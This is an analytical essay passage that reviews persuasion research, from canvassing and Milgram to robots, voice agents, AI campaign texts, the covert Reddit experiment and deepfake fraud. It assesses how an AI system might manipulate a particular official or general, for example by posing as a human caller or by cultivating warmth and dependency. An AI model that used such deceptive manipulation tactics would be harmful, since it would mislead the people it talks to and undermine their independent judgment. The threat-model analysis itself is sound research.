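Campaigns to get Americans to vote provide evidence from outside the university, and voting takes more effort than ticking boxes. J-PAL, a network that runs and summarises randomised trials, describes an experiment by Alan Gerber and Donald Green in New Haven. A canvasser's visit raised turnout by 8.7 percentage points among the people reached. Each mailing raised it by 0.5 points. Telephone calls had no detectable effect, although callers and canvassers gave the same information.

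The telephone result is disputed. In *Do Get-Out-the-Vote Calls Reduce Turnout?* (2005), Kosuke Imai found that the New Haven team had not carried out the random assignment as planned. After adjusting for this, he estimated that the calls had raised turnout by about five points. *Mobilizing peripheral partisan voters* summarizes later research and also reports that calls can work, but only if they are professional and of high quality. It reports average turnout gains of about 0.75 points for direct mail and 0.29 for text messages, and that people who hear about an election from a friend are significantly more likely to vote.

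The advantage of door-to-door canvassing has shrunk too. A follow-up study in six places, also described by J-PAL, found that canvassing raised voter turnout by 7.1 percentage points among people who could be reached. When Green, McGrath and Aronow pooled 71 canvassing experiments, the average gain was about 2.5 points.

These gains apply only to people who come to the door, and in the six-place follow-up canvassers reached between 14% and 45% of the households they tried. If a campaign reaches 30% of the people on its list and raises turnout among them by 2.5 points, turnout across the whole list rises by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 points, the same as the average for direct mail. Canvassing a whole city is also slow. But the official who must decide by evening is only one person, so the 2.5-point figure is the relevant one for her, provided that the visitor gets in.

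High stakes don't necessarily make people easier to mobilise. *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* reanalyses 240 American experiments and finds that visits, calls, letters and text messages had effects 33% to 76% smaller in prominent elections, when people are already paying attention and hearing from many others. An official in a crisis may be similarly hard to influence because many other people are trying to reach her.

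Doorstep conversations change opinions much less than they change behaviour. In three experiments in Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019), 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. Conversations at the door in which people exchanged personal stories shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and in the immigration experiment the effect lasted at least four months. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 0.08 is 2 points, about what remained of the AI's effect in the British policy chats after five to ten months.

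The canvassers who used arguments without stories had no detectable effect, even though facts and evidence worked best in the text contests. This may be because their conversations lasted only about five minutes and the researchers didn't measure attitudes until at least four days later, when much of the effect of a text chat may also have faded.

Exchanging stories by telephone shifted attitudes by 0.04 standard deviations, half the 0.08 shift at the door. The callers and canvassers spoke to different people, so this isn't a clean comparison. Among people who stayed long enough to say how they felt about the policy, Kalla and Broockman estimate effects of 0.10 at the door and 0.08 by telephone. Dividing the overall effect by the effect on those who stayed gives a rough estimate of the share who stayed: 80% at the door (0.08/0.10) and 50% by telephone (0.04/0.08). This suggests that the canvassers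 at the door did better mostly because fewer people ended the conversation early, and that they were not much more persuasive once a conversation was under way.

### A hand on the arm

Touch is the one advantage of meeting in person that a call can't provide. In *The Use of Interpersonal Touch in Securing Compliance* (1980), Willis and Hamm asked strangers to sign a petition. They got signatures from 81% of the people they touched lightly on the arm and 55% of those they didn't touch. In *The Midas Touch* (1984), Crusco and Wetzel had waitresses briefly touch some diners when bringing their change. The average tip was 12% without a touch, 14% with a touch on the shoulder and 17% with a touch on the hand.

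Later research on touch is less reliable than its volume suggests. The psychologist Nicolas Guéguen produced a good deal of it, and journals have retracted some of his papers on other subjects after Nicholas Brown and James Heathers questioned his data. Touch can also backfire. In *Touch, Compliance, and Homophobia*, Dolinski (2010) found that Polish men were less likely to do a favour for a man who had touched them. All of these requests were small, and touch may well backfire with a large one, such as a stranger asking the general to move his troops.

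### When the experimenter left the room

The best-known evidence that physical presence can get people to do something serious comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock each time the man answered a question wrongly. The man was working with Milgram and received no shocks. According to Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974), 65% of the volunteers continued to the highest voltage when the experimenter sat a few feet away, but only about 21% did when he left after the first instructions and gave his orders by telephone. Some of the volunteers he telephoned gave weaker shocks than he ordered while assuring him that they were raising the voltage.

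The victim's presence had the opposite effect. When he sat in the same room as the volunteer, 40% of volunteers went to the end, and when the volunteer had to force his hand onto a metal plate, 30% did. Being in the room gave the victim more influence, just as it had for the experimenter. A manipulator in the official's office would likewise have to compete with anyone else there who tried to talk her out of signing, such as her deputy or secretary.

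Critics have long argued that many of the volunteers saw through the deception. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished survey of the volunteers and found that those who believed the man was in pain were more likely to refuse. This casts more doubt on the 65% obedience rate than on the difference between giving orders in the room and by telephone, unless the experimenter's absence also changed what people believed. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found that the distance between the volunteer and the experimenter was one of eight factors that predicted obedience.

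A Dutch experiment found a similar drop without electric shocks. In *Administrative Obedience* (1986), Meeus and Raaijmakers told people to make disparaging remarks to a job applicant during a test he had to pass to be hired. About 92% made all the remarks when the experimenter stayed in the room, compared with 36% when he left. Each group had only about two dozen people, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

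### Why presence affects actions more than opinions

A voter can nod at the canvasser, close the door and keep his opinion without anyone knowing. But a request has to be answered on the spot, and many people find it unpleasant to refuse someone who is standing in front of them. If presence mainly makes it harder to say no, it should have a large effect on requests and a small one on private opinions, which is the pattern in these experiments.

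Selection could in principle produce the same pattern, if people who open their doors are more agreeable than people who don't, or if students pick friendly faces when they ask in person. The first possibility can't explain Kalla and Broockman's doorstep results, because they compared only people who had come to the door and identified themselves. Their canvassers also visited the comparison group, asked for the person by name and then talked briefly about another subject. In the proofreading experiment, students couldn't pick friendly faces because they had to approach every sixth person, and asking in person still worked better. In the questionnaire experiment, students did approach slightly more women than would be expected from the make-up of the whole university, but women were no more likely to agree than men.

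The evidence for social pressure is stronger. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers to homes near Chicago and warned some households with a flyer the day before. The warning reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When the flyer included a "do not disturb" box to tick, donations fell by 28% to 42%. This suggests that some people had been giving partly because of social pressure, not only because they wanted to.

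But a persuader doesn't always need a body to apply social pressure. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) describes a letter that listed whether the recipient and their neighbours had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the election. It raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, nearly as much as the original New Haven visits and over ten times the average for direct mail. The letter worked because people expected their neighbours to find out whether they had voted. A persuader who can credibly tell the general that his fellow officers will learn what he decides has some of the same power from a distance.

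Roghanizad and Bohns put more weight on trust than on the awkwardness of refusing. People in their proofreading experiment said that refusing would be more uncomfortable in person than by email, but the difference was fairly small (3.4 against 3.0 on the researchers' scale). Their trust in the person asking differed more (5.7 against 4.4). That is reasonable, since an email from a stranger may be a fraud, while someone holding a stack of questionnaires on campus is very likely a student. However, people may not like to admit that they agreed out of awkwardness. Doubts about identity also can't explain why, even among friends, asking in person worked best, since friends presumably knew each other's faces and voices.

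Attention, trust and the difficulty of refusing probably all contribute. The awkwardness of refusing may be enough to get the official's signature, but it works less well on officers who have to carry out an order when the general can't see them. Some of them may say they obeyed while doing something else, as some of Milgram's volunteers did.

People may also follow an order given by phone if the caller seems to have authority. For *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone hospital nurses, introduce himself as a doctor they had never met, and order a dose of an unfamiliar drug that was twice the maximum printed on the label. Although the nurses had no proof of who he was, 21 of the 22 were about to give the drug when an observer stopped them.

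Rank and Jacobson (1977) ran a similar experiment in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, with a drug the nurses knew well and colleagues they could consult. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. The order came by telephone in both experiments, so the second group's protection came from knowing enough to doubt it and having someone to ask.

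## Experiments that give an artificial agent a voice, face or body

The nurses who were ready to give a double dose had heard only a man's voice on the telephone. AI can now produce a voice like that, and engineers can add a robot body or a face on a screen. It is hard to say how much each addition helps it persuade, because most of the research used machines that could barely talk.

In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) explain that before generative AI, researchers mostly studied how people respond to behaviour fixed in advance. Often a hidden operator controlled the robot. These experiments can't show how persuasive a robot would be today, but they can show what a body adds when the words stay the same. People's reactions to a physical body have presumably changed less than the machines have.

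### Separating physical form from presence

A robot in the room differs from a character on a screen in two ways. It is a solid object, not a drawing, and it shares the person's space. To separate these, researchers compare three versions of an agent that say and do the same things:

- a robot in the room;
- the same robot on a screen, by live video;
- a virtual character on a screen.

The robot on the screen and the virtual character differ only in physical form, so comparing them shows the effect of form. Comparing the robot in the room with the same robot on a screen shows the effect of co-presence, or being in the same place as the person. The robot in the room differs from the virtual character in both ways, so an experiment that compares only those two can't separate the effects.

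*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments on robots and virtual characters. Robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on a screen, and people saw them more favourably. When both were on a screen, people responded no differently to a robot than to a virtual character. Li concluded that people were responding to a robot's presence rather than its physical form.

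An experiment by Kiesler and colleagues (2008) fits this pattern less well. *Appearance* (McDonnell and Mutlu, 2021) describes its four versions: a robot in the room, a life-size video projection of the robot, a life-size projection of a virtual copy, and the virtual copy on a computer screen. People generally responded less favourably to each successive version, so form and size may matter a little too.

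*Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019), the largest of the older reviews, examined 65 studies, published between 2003 and 2017, that compared physical agents with virtual ones. The results wholly favoured the physical agent in 63.1% of the studies and partly favoured it in 15.4%. There was no difference in 15.4%, and the results went against the physical agent in 6.1%.

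These percentages show how often a body helped, not how much. Sixty-five tiny advantages would produce the same figure as 65 large ones, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. "Helped" also covers many outcomes besides persuasion. In one negotiation experiment counted in the robot's favour, people scored higher against a physical robot than against its virtual copy, which is hardly evidence that the physical robot was more persuasive. Deng and colleagues also judge that an agent without a body is good enough for tasks in which people have to reveal personal information, so a manipulator who wants the official's secrets may not need one.

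In a more relevant experiment from their review, Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) had a humanoid robot direct people in moving some books, either in the room or on live video. People greeted the robot and helped it with the ordinary tasks in both cases, but they were more likely to throw books in the bin when the robot asking them to was in the room. This was still true when the researchers added information to the video to make the robot's gestures clearer, so the people watching by video probably hadn't just misunderstood. Presence made a difference for the request that people had a reason to refuse, much as it does between humans.

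### Gifts and orders from robots

A robot's presence doesn't always help. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, had either a young man or a small humanoid robot called Nao offer people a cookie, or a cookie and $2 for eating it. Some people met the man or the robot at a university in New Zealand. Others, in the United States, saw a photograph online and said what they would do. The model that Lebrun and colleagues fitted to the results implies these acceptance rates:

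| Offer | Man, photograph | Man, in person | Robot, photograph | Robot, in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 26% | 65% | 53% | 61% |
| Cookie and $2 | 12% | 24% | 40% | 30% |

People were much more likely to accept when they met the man in person, but meeting the robot in person made no significant difference. The robot result is unusual, because by Lebrun and colleagues' count, 79% of the 39 effects in Li's survey favoured physically present robots.

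It is also weaker than it looks, because the people who saw a photograph only imagined the offer, were older and lived in another country, so presence was one of several differences between the groups. The table also leaves out everyone who noticed the offer and kept walking, 17 people for the man and 388 for the robot. If they count as refusals, the man's acceptance rate in person falls to about 38% and the robot's to about 10%. These figures are rough, since the same student could walk past the robot several times, but they suggest that the robot's main problem was getting people to stop.

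Offering money backfired for both the robot and the man. People who turn down an offer like this often suspect a hidden catch, such as a poisoned cookie. Online, participants were less suspicious of the robot, rating the chance of hidden reasons behind the paid offer at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.1 for the man. A clumsy bribe might therefore arouse slightly less suspicion if it came from a machine, though it would still work less well than offering no bribe.

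People's reactions to pictures of a robot may not carry over to meeting it in person. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, found that online participants rated a robot's mind more highly when it was described as more capable of thought and feeling, or shown behaving sociably. Each raised ratings by about 0.8 standard deviations. Neither effect appeared when people played a puzzle game with the robot in person.

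Experiments in which robots give orders have had mixed results. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) gave people the tedious job of finding military vehicles in blurry radar images. When someone asked to stop, a coach urged them several times to keep practising, using prompts from Milgram's experiments. The coach was a woman, a Nao humanoid robot, or a modified robot vacuum cleaner, either beside the person or on live video. People kept going for up to 11 minutes for a robot, but they complied more with the human. Being in the room and looking more human had only weak effects.

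The first of their two experiments had 30 people in each of the room and video groups, so it could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. The second, in a group with a strict chain of command, gave similar results. Milgram found a much bigger drop when the experimenter left the room, but his experimenter was on the telephone and couldn't see what the volunteers did. A coach on a webcam can still watch, which may be why distance mattered less here. If so, an AI system that can see the official through her own camera would have the same advantage.

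*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) summarises other experiments on whether people obey robots. In one, people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, but in another they complied more with a robot that had no authority. People also protested more when a robot told them to continue a dull task than when a human did, and they were reluctant to accept punishment from a robot. But when Hou and colleagues put a participant in a team with a human and a robot, whichever of the two had authority was more influential. If that holds more widely, a machine can gain influence when an institution gives it authority, with or without a convincing body.

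### Language models that speak

The newest experiments use agents that can hold a real conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, October 2026) reported a trial with 616 people in Britain. Most of them spent about ten minutes talking aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to hold an assigned position but didn't tell it to persuade anyone, and they limited each reply to roughly 90 words.

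The model moved people by 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 10 when it argued that feminism has not gone far enough, and by 0.38 points when it argued the opposite. These shifts equal about 10 and 4 points on a 100-point scale. The larger shift is similar to the effects of typed chats about British policies, so language models can clearly persuade people through speech too. It is unknown whether speech makes them more or less persuasive, because this trial had no typed chats for comparison.

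The model argued both positions in the same voice, but it was more than twice as persuasive for one as for the other. When it argued the less persuasive position, that feminism has gone too far, it hedged and changed the subject more often, and it engaged with the reasons of only a quarter of the people who disagreed. Its arguments seem to have mattered more than how it sounded, although there may just be fewer good arguments for that position. People rated the model about equally persuasive on both positions, so they were poor judges of what had influenced them.

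*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), a study of synthetic Mandarin speech, reports that voice qualities influenced listeners more than wording did. It relies heavily on what listeners said had swayed them, so the finding should be treated with caution. Their complaints are still useful. One said that awkward pauses made the speaker seem unsure, and others disliked robotic delivery.

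A smaller experiment included both text and speech. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a statement after every message from GPT-5. The 24 people who talked with it aloud moved significantly further towards its position than a control group that discussed something else. They could also read a transcript while they talked, so the experiment didn't test voice alone.

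This study is too small to show whether voice persuades better than text. The voice group had 24 people, and the nearest text group had 32. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 10.6 points, which is larger than most persuasive effects measured so far. Reliably detecting a three-point advantage for voice would take about 700 people in each group.

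### Adding a face

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) report the largest recent trial to compare text with a visible, speaking agent. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, no conversation, or a spoken conversation with one of four animated avatars: a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. The conversations were about sustainability and lasted at least five minutes. Before and afterwards, people chose between products with more or less packaging in a simulated shop.

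People who talked with an avatar chose between 0.40 and 0.61 more of the greener products, out of four, than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot had no effect (0.002). The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the avatar of an unnamed woman, because both had the same neutral manner and gave the same facts. People who talked with her chose 0.40 more of the greener products than those who used the chatbot (interval 0.10 to 0.67), a substantial gain of ten percentage points in the share of greener choices.

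But neither the avatars nor the chatbot changed how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause, their willingness to share climate information, or their support for climate policies. Choosing greener products also cost people nothing, because they didn't have to buy them. Two months later, after some people had had another conversation, only the whale's group was still choosing significantly more green products than the control group.

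The chatbot's failure is odd, given how well typed persuasion has worked elsewhere, but its instructions may explain it. It took short turns, could bring up one comparison of packaging, and otherwise gave figures only when asked. So this trial compared a talking face with a text persuader that couldn't pack its messages with claims the way the AI systems tested by Hackenburg and colleagues did. The trial also can't separate the effect of the face from the effects of the voice and of having people speak their answers aloud.

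The celebrities did no better than the unnamed woman at changing people's choices, even though participants knew who the celebrities were meant to be. The researchers had told everyone that the figures were simulations, so this result is weak evidence of what happens when people believe the real person is speaking.

Two other comparisons found less benefit from adding a voice or face. In *Future You* (2025), people talked with an AI version of their older selves by text, by voice or through an avatar, and the psychological benefits were equivalent. But careers and advice took up about half of the typed conversations, while people who spoke talked more about family and the direction of their lives. An agent might therefore learn more about what the general cares about by speaking with him than by typing. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week trial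 that found no significant difference in loneliness between people who typed to an AI and people who used either of two voice modes.

A more realistic face isn't necessarily more persuasive. McDonnell and Mutlu describe a game about surviving a crash landing in which people followed advice more readily from a cartoon-like assistant than from a photorealistic one, perhaps because the realistic face was unattractive. In another experiment, people were less likely to choose advice from an avatar than from a robot or a human, even when the avatar was the expert. But a digital double of a doctor influenced people's decisions in the same way as the doctor himself. An avatar that copies a suitable person may be more persuasive than one that merely looks human.

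Hardly anyone has tested language models in robot bodies as persuaders. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) describes an early experiment with Pepper, a humanoid robot that ran on a language model. People found its voice and gestures especially effective, but the researchers considered their findings preliminary. Nobody has yet repeated the three-way comparison with a robot that talks as well as the best chatbots.

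### Having no body and being known as a machine

Lacking a body and being recognizable as a machine are separate handicaps for an AI system, though people often treat them as one. A robot in a lobby has a body, but people can see that it is a machine and may distrust it for that reason. A chatbot that passes for a human avoids any such distrust even though it has no body.

Gallegos and colleagues (2026) measured that distrust in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some people were told that the writer was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people moved or how accurate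 they thought the message was.

The experiment could have missed a small difference, because with about 530 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points. But it would have clearly detected a label that removed most of the AI's influence. The lack of such an effect weakens part of the fingerprint argument. However, the messages were short, written arguments about policy, and readers can judge an argument without caring who wrote it.

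People respond better to sympathy when they believe it comes from a human. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues report nine experiments with 6,282 people, who described an emotional experience and received a supportive reply written by an AI. Participants who believed a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it, than the others did. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and was smaller when a reply only showed understanding.

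So being known as a machine probably weakens an AI system's persuasiveness only slightly when it tells the official that the order is legal, and more when it tells her that it knows how frightened she must be. The second kind of appeal matters most to a manipulator who works through friendship or loyalty. Rubin and colleagues measured how people felt about the replies, but didn't test whether the less comforting ones also had less influence on what people did.

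### Passing as human on a call

If the AI system phones the official and she takes it for a human adviser, its sympathy counts for as much as a human's, and its voice may make it seem more thoughtful than its writing would. If its human rival also phones her, neither has the advantage of being in the room.

But the AI system would lose some of its lead by speaking. Each of the long messages it sent in the typed contests would take about two minutes to say, and a caller who answered every question at that length would soon sound strange. An AI caller that has to sound human may do about as well as the AI that was held to human speed and length in text, which matched very strong human persuaders but did not clearly beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that humans may do better by audio, video or in person than they did by typing.

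The disguise also adds the risk that the official will discover her caller is a machine that has lied to her. In the labelling experiments, people learned the source along with the message, so the results don't show how much influence an AI would keep after such a discovery. For an appeal that rests on facts, an openly artificial adviser might do nearly as well without this risk.

Calls from AIs posing as humans could also hurt human callers. Rubin and colleagues found that people felt less supported by a supposedly human reply when they suspected AI had helped with it. If officials come to expect artificial voices on the phone, they may suspect a real friend who calls, though they will not suspect one who visits in person.

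## AI influence outside short laboratory conversations

People in the persuasion experiments had already agreed to talk. Outside an experiment, an AI system trying to influence an official first has to get her to answer. Tadepalli looked for effects of AI persuasion in elections and on social media, where campaigns and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to use it, and found almost none.

### The 2026 American midterms

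Campaigns spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. In early September, the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had counted at least 164 such ads and at least $80 million in spending. The $187 million total was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, as Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents imitated most often in AI-made fake videos (deepfakes), won his Senate race in Texas, according to Javaid (2026) in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

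Tadepalli adds that effective AI ads should have caused a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

These ads are weak evidence about AI persuasion. Nobody assigned them at random, so Republicans might have done even worse without them. The $187 million was less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for all political advertising in the cycle. An ad made with AI also can't answer a viewer's objections, and in most cases a human strategist presumably chose the message and AI produced the pictures.

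AI may have made some ads less convincing. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes an experiment in which the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants put AI disclaimers on real and fake videos. Voters became significantly more distrustful of the videos with disclaimers. Similar labels had made no clear difference to how convincing written policy arguments were, perhaps because a video, unlike an argument, mainly serves as proof that something happened.

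Chatbots that text voters are closer to the AI persuaders in the experiments. Tadepalli cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* for a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that another campaign sent AI texts to more than 1.1 million undecided voters and got just over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9%.

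One vendor, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, reports more success. He says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that 5–10% of people respond. He also says that his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Both claims can be true if each person received between four and twelve texts.

### What 100,000 texts can achieve

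The number of votes a texting campaign changes is roughly

people texted × reply rate × share of repliers whose vote changes.

For the last term, Futurism gives a figure of 4% (one participant in 25) from an experiment in which chatbots talked to voters. The table applies this figure to 100,000 people who each receive a text.

| Reply rate | Conversations | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (Wisconsin) | 900 | 36 |
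| 1.7% (Tadepalli's example) | 1,700 | 68 |
| 10% (the vendor's highest figure) | 10,000 | 400 |
| 100% (as in an experiment) | 100,000 | 4,000 |

At a reply rate of 1.7%, an AI system that was twice as persuasive would change 136 votes instead of 68. A system that persuaded everyone who replied would change 1,700, still less than half the number the ordinary system would change if everyone talked to it.

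Even 68 votes may be an overestimate. Tadepalli reports that only 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Santalucia gives the same range for people who exchange ten or more texts, which can take much less than an hour. If only 15% of the 1,700 have a substantial conversation, the campaign changes about ten votes. Some of those who reply will also be supporters already.

A plain text reminding people to vote raises turnout by about 0.29 percentage points on average, so sending 100,000 of them would bring out about 290 extra voters. If all of them support the candidate, the candidate's margin grows by 290. Each changed vote adds two to the margin, because the opponent loses a vote and the candidate gains one, so 68 changed votes add 136. Changing people's votes may therefore contribute less to the margin than reminding supporters to vote.

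Simon similarly argues that getting someone's attention is the hard part of persuasion. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. That would be a saving of a quarter to a half, which is useful but not revolutionary. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all outside experiments.

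The average reply rate, though, is a poor guide to whether an AI could reach a particular official. She probably won't read a stranger's text, but an AI system that already drafts her letters has her attention every day.

### Influence operations

Covert political campaigns have also had trouble finding an audience. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, in May 2024, described five that had used its models. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for a campaign that triggers a policy response or calls for violence. Tadepalli notes that many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

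More recent operations have been more successful. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), an article in The Record, describes a Russian group that set up a fake research centre in Latin America with local staff who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The group used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of its claims spread widely enough that officials publicly denied them. An Iranian group invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under their names in about a dozen outlets. Its AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

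A denial shows that a claim reached people, but not that they believed it. Still, the Iranian group's articles were published, while its comments had no apparent effect. Much the same AI presumably helped write both, but the articles carried the names of a journalist and an outlet, which gave them some credibility. In the Russian case, real people with a local address provided that credibility. Humans ran both operations, so neither shows what an AI system could organise on its own.

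Tadepalli also doubts that the hundreds of fake accounts that recently argued for selling Nvidia's chips to China changed anybody's mind. He may well be right, but people can only judge the fake accounts that have been detected, and more convincing ones would look like ordinary people.

### A covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. From late 2024 they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Linch reports that the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users. According to the researchers' draft summary, the AI comments earned deltas 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the version, compared with about 3% for human comments. The version that guessed a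 person's age, sex and politics from their old posts did barely better than the generic one, at 18% compared with 17%.

Users had not consented to the experiment, but the researchers told the model that they had. The forum's rules also forbade undisclosed AI comments. The AI's false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. After the moderators exposed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish the study.

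Other researchers can't check how the team chose its posts or compared the AI with humans. Commenters on the forum vary a lot in how hard they try, so any careful commenter would rank high. The false identities gave the AI an authority that an honest human lacked, and nobody can tell how much of its success was due to them. Linch thinks the deceit makes the experiment more realistic, since an AI system or an operator with bad intentions would also lie. That seems right, but it means the result is evidence about manipulation by an impostor rather than about better arguments.

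Linch also compares this result with an OpenAI test in which paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of arguments from that forum. The 78th and 98th percentiles are 1.3 standard deviations apart on a bell curve, and he takes this difference as a sign that laboratory tests may underestimate AI. I think it is weak evidence for that, because the two tests used different judges and different human comparison groups.

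### Fraud with borrowed voices and faces

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, seemingly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call in which the officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million in 15 transfers. According to the South China Morning Post's *‘Everyone looked real’* (2024), the figures on the screen hardly conversed with the employee. They asked for a self-introduction, gave orders and ended the meeting abruptly.

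The fraudsters needed very little skill in conversation because the employee already had a reason to obey the chief financial officer, and the video removed the doubt about who was asking. A similar trick on the official would work only if someone she obeys or trusts could plausibly call her about the order.

A few months later, an executive at Ferrari received messages and then a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. Bloomberg's *‘I Need to Identify You’* (2024) reports that the executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This fits the fingerprint argument's prediction that an impostor can copy a voice but not everything two people have shared. One question was enough to end the call, but the executive had to think of asking it.

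Romance scams take longer and rely much more on conversation. The scammer builds a relationship over weeks, mostly by text, and then asks for money. In *Romance scammers' favorite lies exposed* (2023), the US Federal Trade Commission counted nearly 70,000 reports from 2022, with total losses of $1.3 billion and a median loss of $4,400. Humans presumably did nearly all of the persuading. These losses show that a persuader the victim has never met can get far more than the few pence at stake in the donation experiment.

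*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) compared AI with human operators in a week of text conversations with people who didn't know which was which. At the end, 46% of people complied with a harmless request from the AI, compared with 18% for the human operators. People also trusted the AI more. Agreeing to a harmless request is very different from handing over savings, but the AI still outperformed the human operators over a week, which is much longer than a 14-minute chat.

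None of these cases gives a success rate, because newspapers report the fraud that took $25 million but seldom report failed attempts. Romance scammers also contact huge numbers of people and pursue only those who respond, so their victims may be unusually lonely or trusting. A manipulator who needs one particular official can't select his target that way.

### Relationships formed through text alone

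Researchers can avoid this selection by assigning people to a relationship at random. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did so in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a trial at AISI and the University of Oxford. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults exchanged typed messages with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some discussed personal matters and others British policy.

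The researchers made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting its internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the person. Each week, people rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Those with a warm version scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with a cold one. They also moved 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, and were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

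Yet people enjoyed the warm versions less over time. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth conversation. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The warmest model was also less popular than a moderately warm one.

At the end, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group who had talked to it once, which implies that roughly 28% of that group took the extra time.

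Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of people as showing signs of dependency, because they wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. But sorting people by whether two noisy measures rise or fall would put about a quarter of them in each of the four groups by chance. Comparing the warm and cold models is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one, one more fell into this group, equivalent to a rise from, for example, about 21% to just over 25%.

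Because people were randomly assigned to versions, earlier loneliness can't explain these differences. People became more attached to an AI with no voice, face or body just because of how it wrote. After a month with a warm version, they were also 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, although nobody had instructed the model to argue for this view.

However, someone can be attached to an AI without doing what it says. The trial's closest measure of practical influence was reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice. Warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points, while talking about personal matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6. So an AI adviser may gain more influence over the general by talking with him about his personal troubles than by being warm. The trial didn't test whether either would make people follow advice they had reason to reject.

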